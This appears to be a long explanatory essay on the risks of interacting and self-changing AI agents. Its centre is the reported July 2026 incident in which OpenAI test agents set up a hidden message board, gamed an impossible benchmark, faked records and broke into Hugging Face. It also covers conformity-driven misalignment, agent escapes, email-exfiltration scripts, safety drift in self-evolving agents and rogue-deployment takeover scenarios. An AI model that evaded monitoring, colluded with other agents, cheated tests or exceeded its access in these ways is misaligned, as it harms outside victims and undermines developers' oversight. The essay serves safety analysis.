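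Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied a bias that agents pass on without stating it. In "subliminal prompting", text that seems unrelated to a topic makes a model more likely to mention that topic. Prompting one agent this way affected a network of six, in two different arrangements. The bias weakened with distance from the first agent but did not vanish. A warning against suspicious messages might not help, since the messages need not look suspicious. However, an effect that weakens at every step is much less alarming than one that multiplies.

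The most direct comparison between an agent alone and an agent in a group comes from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). Each agent gave aligned answers when the researchers questioned it alone, but a whole population could settle on a misaligned position because its members conformed to one another. A minority of stubborn agents could push the group across if it was large enough:

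S ≥ z × N,

where S is the number of stubborn agents, N is the size of the population and z is a critical share that depends on the model. If z were 0.2, it would take 20 stubborn agents to tip a population of 100. After they left, the remaining agents would keep the misaligned position, because each would still see the others holding it.

This would make control harder. If a company found and removed the 20 agents responsible, the problem would remain, and testing the other agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. The study also notes that someone could manipulate a model in the same way without a real group. A single agent might conform just as readily after reading invented messages from a crowd. In that case, the danger would come from what the agent reads, and other agents would be only one source of it.

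### Contrived scenarios, role play and weak teams

A sceptic could say that the researchers found failures because they designed their experiments to produce them. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and assigned higher view counts to the false news stories. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred their messages to spread. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. The problem was smaller in at least one more realistic setting, an imitation social network, where the planted messages spread poorly. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread such messages, but none that was very successful.

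The objection is weaker against the experiment with incompatible instructions. Anthropic based that experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and two departments could plausibly give their agents conflicting orders. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also shows that harmful group behaviour can occur outside experiments designed to produce it.

The agents may also be acting out parts that the prompt suggests. A model playing a cost specialist may ignore ethics because its training text describes cost specialists who do. Shen and colleagues tried to control for this by giving the lone agent the same list of roles and asking it to imagine their discussion before writing its report. The gap remained, although imagining a whole team is different from playing one narrow role in it. In *Mind Viruses*, the infected agents often wrote like science fiction characters, with much talk of resonance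 and consciousness, which looks like role play.

Role play makes the results less useful as evidence of what a model would do under another prompt, but actions an agent takes while playing a role, such as deleting files, can still do harm. If a prompt can bring out a dangerous role, other agents in a group can supply that prompt without any person intending it. The copies that sabotaged one another inferred that they were in a fight, although their instructions didn't mention rivals.

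The last objection is that groups of agents are often too incompetent to be dangerous. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours, every game was bad. The groups of 80 proposed 876 changes to the code with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but few made it into the finished program. A group that cannot combine its work on a game would probably struggle to carry out a complicated plan against its operators.

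The agents' incompetence does not prevent failures such as the flooded job queue, which happened because they coordinated badly. That incompetence may also be temporary. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by staying out of one another's files, and Sonnet 5 agents did so while sharing files. Sharing files did not improve the Sonnet 5 agents' games, but the agents had become better at working together without any change in how people supervised them.

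## What part did interaction play in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and organised the attack together. Unlike the agents in laboratory experiments, they had not been set up as a group, and they harmed an outside company. The evidence suggests that many of the agents would have tried to cheat on their tests even without contact, and that contact turned the cheating into a mass attack.

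Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

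### Impossible tasks and a shared channel

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the flag. This mistake in the test left many agents with no honest way to pass.

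About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's technical report adds that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

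There had been warnings since late June, when agents were already leaving one another messages on an internal service. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), a lawsuit since filed against OpenAI by California's attorney general alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI allegedly took the suspicious activity for part of the test and carried on. The agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then replaced the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating again within a day.

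The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent the next days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information there about how the scorer worked.

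On 11 July agents exploited security weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems and shared private records from them on the board. Early the next day a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, six days after the lockout.

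### Delegation, vetoes and sacrifices

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. It had a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the group's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. However, other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided the attackers among different lines of work.

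The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, or "VETO" to block a proposal. In one team, only one agent was supposed to change a particular shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent did not answer, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

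Other attempts to coordinate went badly. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for anyone to reply. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. Nineteen agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

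The group's most unusual feature was that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to do this. One message authorised a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on.

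Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and expected the scorer to fail them for it. However, some agents did help others to their own disadvantage, and many shared discoveries that brought them no benefit.

OpenAI believes that agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent, according to Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. If so, the same board might have had much less effect on agents with different training.

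### Who joined and who declined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 per cent of them joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. On 11 July the share of agents involved rose rapidly from about 20 per cent after one agent confirmed a way in.

The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts. It labelled only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for their own task,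 and the board influenced them more by spreading news than by putting pressure on them.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged that it was going beyond the intended scope, then used both the test and the other agents' behaviour to justify continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

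The investigators describe one agent that refused outright to take part in malicious activity after it saw that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account for malicious uploads, perhaps to reach hidden records. A second agent kept using stolen login details but did not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it saw a serious ethical risk.

No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a person. Between three and six considered it, and their reasons for not doing so included that reporting was not their task and that they had no way to reach anyone. Developers could give agents an easy way to report wrongdoing, but that might not have been enough here, since even the agents that considered reporting did not look for a way to do it.

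In at least one case, discussion on the board stopped an agent from acting. The agent had gained access to someone's email account and considered writing to a researcher to request private data, but first asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. So the group could restrain its members, although the agent that vetoed the idea was itself a leading participant in the attack.

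### What the group could do that a lone agent could not

Wijk and colleagues list several things the group of agents did that they think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have managed, even if it ran for a very long time. The agents built easier versions of many test programs, developed tools for faking parts of their own records, and learned something about how the scorer ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see.

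A lone agent, however capable, could not have run some of the experiments. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does next. With the board, an agent could arrange for a message to reach the others after its own run had ended. The board also kept agents' notes, so later agents could start from what earlier ones had learned.

Communication also changed how many agents could use a discovery. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way into a company's systems by itself. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

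1 − (499/500)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91.

A break-in is therefore likely even if no agent sends a message, because so many are trying. On average, only 2.4 agents would find a way in on their own, but hundreds can follow if the first one to succeed can tell the rest.

The real attack fits this pattern fairly well. One agent found the first way into Hugging Face, and another found the route to much deeper access. Both had help from the board, including a request from the founder to look for login details, so it is uncertain whether either would have succeeded alone. According to the lawsuit, about 700 agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, an average of about 25 each, and repairs occupied the company's security team for two weeks. One or two intruders would probably have caused less work.

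### What the agents were already doing

The strongest reason to doubt that interaction was important is that the agents were trying to cheat before they met. They typically found the board while looking for a way around an impossible task, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already misbehaving to some degree. The 90 per cent who joined the attack are therefore a poor guide to how the model usually behaves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the number was 20,000, only 6 per cent ever used the board.

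By 13 July the group had also failed in its aim of finding a general way past the scorer it imagined. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. It may have distracted them, since an agent that had worked out its flag and submitted it would have passed. Agents on the board warned newcomers not to look at their flags for fear of disqualification, so a mistaken belief spread along with the useful discoveries. A lone agent might have made the same mistake, because the belief came from the published paper.

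A single-agent baseline would help to show what part interaction played. OpenAI would need to give the same model the same impossible tasks in an environment with the same weaknesses, but block every channel between agents. It could then count how many agents tried to cheat and how many attacked an outside company. The investigators could not run this experiment because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

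The timing offers a weaker substitute. From the evening of 8 July, agents on the board had the same incentive to cheat, but for more than two days most of them worked on other schemes. Then one agent reported a way into Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds had switched to that target. If they had each targeted Hugging Face independently, they would probably have started at more scattered times. So interaction seems to have determined the target and the size of the attack, while the tendency to cheat came from the models' training and the faulty test.

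### Copies that turn together

The attack leads Anderson to fear "sudden turns", in which a large group of agents starts to act against its developers at about the same time without any long-standing plot. Many theories of AI takeover concern a system that pursues a hidden goal wherever it runs. The agents in July showed no sign of such a goal and began to misbehave only in a particular situation. But when one copy of a model misbehaves in a given situation, other copies are likely to do the same.

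He describes two ways this could happen. Bad behaviour could spread from agent to agent through messages, or something in a shared environment could set off many agents separately. The second would be a correlated failure, which doesn't require the agents to interact at all. For example, a misleading file in a company's code might affect every copy of an agent that reads it, and cutting communication between the copies would not protect them.

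The Hugging Face attack seems to combine the two. Impossible tasks pushed many copies separately towards cheating, and messages then led them to focus on the same target. This supports Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. It also supports his claim that showing a model has no consistent hidden goal isn't enough to prove it safe.

He also predicts, with less support, that groups of rogue agents will adopt more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with a big goal has more reason to recruit others. As he acknowledges, the July group kept to the modest goal of passing its tests. He published his essay on the same day as the independent investigation, so he could not draw on its findings.

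Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity, she judged that the attack was more than halfway from the test-cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She had expected to find a few separate escapes, and the scale of the cooperation surprised her. She thinks that by about the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", running covertly inside an AI company and outside its control. She argues that they might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company hands over more of its work.

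Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring this. The July agents also lacked much of what her scenario requires. They focused on an automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and nothing suggests that they wanted to keep running after their tests. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool people, so the next group may be harder to notice. Her forecast about the rogue deployment is more useful than the comparison because later events could prove it wrong, though a well-hidden deployment would be hard to rule out.

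### How much the investigators could see

OpenAI chose the period investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. That intrusion may matter more for loss of control than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say they noted all important removals. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

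The first 285 transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, but the final set covered more than 90 per cent. The investigators still could not read them all, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. Any such bias would make interaction look more important than it was, though it would affect the counts of agents and messages less than the descriptions of teamwork.

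Journalists and officials have complained that OpenAI discloses too little. The headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) included a promise to list what the company still had not revealed. In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. In November the company agreed to give METR and three other organisations much deeper access, including to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This could let them study how a tendency to collude develops in training, which was not possible in the July investigation.

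### Incidents that may have involved lone agents

If single agents cause similar trouble, interaction is less important than it seems from the July attack. Single agents seem at first to have caused several other incidents in 2026, though this is doubtful for some of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced one such case in early August. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a real attack by pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Each test run may have contained a single agent, but Anderson says the institute also found copies of the model coordinating across runs through public code repositories and using accounts that other agents had created.

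In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The number of victims doesn't show how many agents took part in each breach or whether they were in contact with each other, so this case can't settle whether interacting systems are riskier than single ones either.

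The case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is a better candidate. After a reset of its context (the text it was working from), an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, so they did no damage. The Hindustan Times describes a single agent and mentions no contact with others. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the material they read. This suggests that an agent can produce a harmful plan without encouragement from a group.

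The California lawsuit alleges that a lone agent also escaped during training, on 20 September. Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. If the allegation is correct, it directly supports the objection that one capable agent is dangerous enough. The pause also suggests that OpenAI took the escape of one agent seriously.

An agent may benefit from other agents' work even if it never exchanges messages with them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which an OpenAI model found security material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. The model was working alone, but it could not have gained access this way if it had been the first agent there. A company that wants to isolate its agents must therefore clean up after each one as well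 as block messages between them.

Earlier in 2026, another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, in events that closely resembled those before the Hugging Face attack. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it.

These are only the incidents that outsiders know about. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has made only 27 of the cases public. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, outsiders cannot tell whether groups or lone agents were behind the other 53 or more, and the public cases may over-represent groups because a swarm is more newsworthy.

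Even with a complete list of incidents, researchers would need to know how long the agents ran to compare the risks. For example, if lone agents had caused 60 of the 80 incidents and groups had caused 20, but lone agents had run for ten times as many hours, groups would have gone wrong more than three times as often per hour. OpenAI would need to publish how long its agents ran with and without a way to reach one another, and how often each kind of run went wrong.

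## Does a system that changes itself stay as safe as it was when tested?

In most experiments published since 2025, AI agents that kept learning after their safety tests became less safe, even when they learned only from harmless work. The argument about interacting and changing systems needs this evidence, because its fourth premise is only that test results stop applying once a system changes. But the experiments mostly measure whether an agent complies with harmful requests, which is only part of keeping control of it.

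### What can change, and who decides what stays

An agent that answers customers for an online shop could change in several ways. It might retrain its own weights on past conversations, or leave the weights alone and keep notes on what pleased people. It might write a small program for tracing parcels and reuse it. It might also rewrite the code that sets how it works, for example so that it drafts three replies and sends the best one. Or the shop might run 100 slightly different agents and copy those with the best ratings. This would change the mix of agents without changing any single agent.

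Someone or something then has to decide which changes stay. If an employee reviews each one, self-modification is much like an ordinary software update. In many research systems an automatic score decides instead. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the process with a short formula. Let θ stand for an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it goes through), τ for the record of what it did on a task, and r for the feedback it received. The next version is then

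θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Designers choose the update rule f to maximise the agent's total score over many tasks, and the score usually measures performance. Unless the score also measures safety, a change that makes the agent both more successful and more dangerous counts as an improvement.

### Why a test result goes out of date

Suppose an agent passes a safety test, and each later update has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a particular safe behaviour. If nothing repairs the damage, the behaviour has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 updates. An agent that updates its memory after every customer could make 100 updates in a morning.

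Shao and colleagues recommend that developers run safety tests before any change goes live, log every change, and keep a safe earlier version to return to. Testing each change first is harder when an agent changes in the middle of a job. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem. A developer would have to pause the job to test each new tool.

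*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that testing the latest version also doesn't show what earlier versions did. If the shop's twelfth version leaks customers' addresses and the thirteenth doesn't, a test of the thirteenth will find no leak, even though the addresses are already exposed. The paper also distinguishes the version that runs from the version that supplies the next edit. The shop could take the twelfth version out of service and still use it to write the thirteenth, which might inherit faults nobody has noticed yet.

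### How much safety the agents lost

Shao and colleagues tested changes to agents' models, memory, tools and workflows, and called the harmful drift they found "misevolution". Unlike the emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code, it occurred without anyone giving the agents harmful examples.

To test memory, the researchers used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. Over three rounds, the agent fixed faults in real software and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these notes in its prompt. To test workflow, they used an automatic search to improve the steps another agent followed on coding problems, over 20 rounds. The weights stayed the same in both cases.

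| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

One fix was an added instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules, and the other was an added instruction to consider safety when combining answers. Both made the agent safer, but neither fully restored its original level of safety. Some of the decline with memory may have come simply from filling the prompt with coding advice, which could make any model more likely to write code.

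The improved workflow made three separate attempts at a program and then chose among them, favouring the most detailed. For a harmful request, the most detailed program was often the most harmful. An engineer checking the workflow for dangers would probably still have approved it.

Models that retrained their own weights also became less safe. One system, Absolute Zero, learns by solving programming problems it sets itself. Its safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. Another agent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, stopped avoiding fraudulent websites after training itself on its own failures. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026)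 reports that this agent completed 55.3 per cent of unsafe tasks after training, up from 39.5 per cent.

A decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A monthly check could easily come just before such a decline and miss it.

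Shao and colleagues tested how other models handle misleading experience by writing 40 sets of memories in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback. Leading models followed the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one case, a medical agent advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. The experiment shows how misleading memories affect an agent, but not how often agents form them, because the researchers wrote the memories.

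The results on tools are weaker evidence that safety changed, because there was no earlier, safer version of the agents to compare them with. The results show that the agents were unsafe from the start. Agents created and reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. Even the best-performing model rejected only 7 per cent of downloaded projects that contained hidden malicious code, though it rejected 69 per cent when told to check each project for safety first.

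Most of these tests concern misuse. An agent that writes a harmful program on request is easier to misuse, but it is still obeying its user. The refund agent is closer to a loss of control, because a rule it had made up led it to work against its owner's interests.

### Comparisons with a frozen copy

A later study, *SEABench* (2026), compared evolved agents with frozen copies across three models. The evolved agents completed 47.2 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the frozen copies, but they also had more safety failures. They failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32 per cent), while the frozen copies failed in 833 of the same number (about 24 per cent). Self-change therefore raised the rate of safety failures by about a third.

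Those rates don't apply to ordinary use, because SEABench searched for situations in which agents would go wrong. Comparing the two groups is more informative than either rate alone. SEABench also found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning could reduce the problem.

*SEABench* does not show whether the damage lasts. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents over time in a simulated household and on the web, letting them store experience only from harmless tasks. The attack success rate rose sharply early on and then stayed high. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. So a company can't assume that an agent that has become less safe will recover as it gains experience.

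### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The agents in these studies mostly changed their notes or their training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that edits its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tries a change and measures the result.

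The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak agent may have strong descendants.

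After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, did not change, and all the gains came from changes to the program around it, such as a better tool for editing files. When the researchers had the original agent write every new version, progress soon slowed, so self-improvement did contribute.

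People kept control of the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring, which the agents could not edit. The agents also ran in isolated environments with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour. But one feature the system invented, making several attempts and choosing the best, was much like the workflow that made Shao's agent more harmful. The score measured only coding, so it can't show whether this feature made these agents more harmful too.

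Zhang and colleagues also applied the system to a safety problem. Their model sometimes produced false claims that it had run a test, and they rewarded agents that stopped doing this. The system found ways to prevent the false claims, but in one case an agent improved its score without solving the underlying problem.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that self-improvement can raise safety, but it rests on only three test tasks per agent and one well-defined fault. The *Cross-Scenario Survey* mentions FailBank, a loop that is designed for safety but takes its suggestions from a teacher model fixed in advance. According to the survey, whether a loop can stay safe without human input remains an open question, though one group of researchers claims to have proved that this is impossible for closed groups of agents. Developers have little reason to leave people out of the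 loop entirely, except to save time and money.

### Selection without anyone's intention

When a population of agents changes through selection, an unwanted trait can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose 1 per cent of the shop's agents give refunds too readily. Customers rate these agents well, so each week they leave 10 per cent more copies than the others. If p is the share of such agents, the ratio of refunders to the rest grows by a factor of 1.1 each week:

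p′ / (1 − p′) = 1.1 × p / (1 − p).

The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 1 to 1, so the number of weeks is

ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

The shop only wanted satisfied customers, but half the agents will be refunders by week 48, and 99 per cent will be by week 96. The growth is easy to miss because refunders still make up only 9 per cent at week 24.

The same arithmetic can be used to work out how many refunders the shop must remove to stop them spreading. If it finds and removes a share r of them each week, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − r), which is below 1 when r is more than one in eleven. Catching 10 per cent a week will therefore slowly get rid of the trait, but catching 5 per cent will only delay it. Inspection also spares the refunders that are hardest to detect, so their way of giving refunds may spread instead.

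These numbers are based on a large population and a constant advantage. In a small population, a rare variant may die out by chance, and the advantage would shrink if the shop noticed how much the refunds cost.

### Would selection favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to AI as a whole. He argues that natural selection works on any systems that vary and compete, and that species that look after themselves typically do better than species that are altruistic towards others. He concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, and that humanity could lose control of its future if these agents are also more intelligent than people.

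"Selfish" here describes an effect and need not involve a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses the word for traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense. Its examples include an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. Those people might welcome the help.

One objection is that people choose which AI systems survive. Breeders, rather than competition for food, determine which dogs have puppies, and centuries of breeding have made dogs friendlier than wolves. Similarly, an AI that nobody wants gets no computers to run on. On this view, the comparison with wild species is misleading because an AI product succeeds by being useful to people.

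In Hendrycks's argument, the answer to this is competition between developers. A breeder who prefers calm dogs can take as long as he likes, but a company that rejects its fastest agents because they are hard to supervise may lose customers to a rival that keeps them. The companies that remain will then be the less careful ones, whatever most developers would have preferred. Breeders can also get traits they didn't want, as when selecting pugs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

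Who is right depends on whether the people who choose an AI system also see and bear the harm it does. A shop that pays for the refunds its agents give will eventually choose agents that give fewer. German petrol stations had no such reason to drop the pricing software that probably raised their margins, because drivers paid the higher prices. Hendrycks is more persuasive about cases like the petrol stations, where others bear the harm, though a law that binds all competitors could remove the advantage of being careless. He identifies a pressure but doesn't measure it, so his argument can't show that the pressure will overcome testing, regulation and customers' preferences.

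### AI research on the next AI

In the largest feedback loop now running, AI systems do part of the research on their successors under human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. The company says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much AI contributes to its AI research and development. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent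 of the work, but did not reach AL5 in any area measured.

These are Anthropic's own figures about itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two weaknesses that the company acknowledges: there is no standard method for such measurements, and using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also says that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

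Unlike the self-changing agents in the experiments, this loop produces a new model, which the company can test before using it. People also choose the goals and decide what to release, but they supervise the daily work less closely. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a person. The low rate of blocking may mean that the agents seldom did anything wrong, or that the monitor missed much of what they did wrong.

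### Can the loop keep itself going?

If better AI speeds up research on AI, each generation might take less time to develop than the last. But the improvements can also shrink. If the first generation improves the next by 10 points, and each later improvement is a fifth smaller, the total gain will never exceed 50 points. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, therefore requires each generation to improve its successor, without human input, by more than it was itself improved.

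Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the idea into a condition that researchers can measure. Three quantities multiply together: how strongly research effort improves algorithms, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, progress speeds up even with no additional staff or computers. They set the first at about 1, since research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5. If e is the remaining one, the condition is

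1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15.

If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, the next model scores about 4.5 points higher on the index. For the next doubling to come as quickly, those points would have to roughly double research productivity, so each point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

The available evidence falls short of this. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit had been close to nothing in February 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then. Each point therefore raised productivity by about 9 per cent (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

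However, 9 per cent is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If productivity had risen by 30 per cent over the first eight points and tripled over the last eight, the total rise would still be about fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have added about 15 per cent, right at the threshold. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

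Several things could prevent such an acceleration. New algorithms may need more computing power to test or to show their full benefit, good data may run short, and the easiest improvements may soon be used up. Progress may also speed up only where AI can check its own results, as in programming and mathematics. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, worked on a problem where a test gave it a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in these narrower abilities more likely in the near term than a general one.

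Progress can be fast even below the threshold, because companies keep adding computers and staff. For control, the time between versions matters more than whether the loop sustains itself. A team that needs two months to test a model can keep up with two new models a year, but if a new one arrives every month, the team will always be reporting on a model that the company has already replaced.

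## Is there a proof that a closed, self-evolving group of AI agents must become unsafe?

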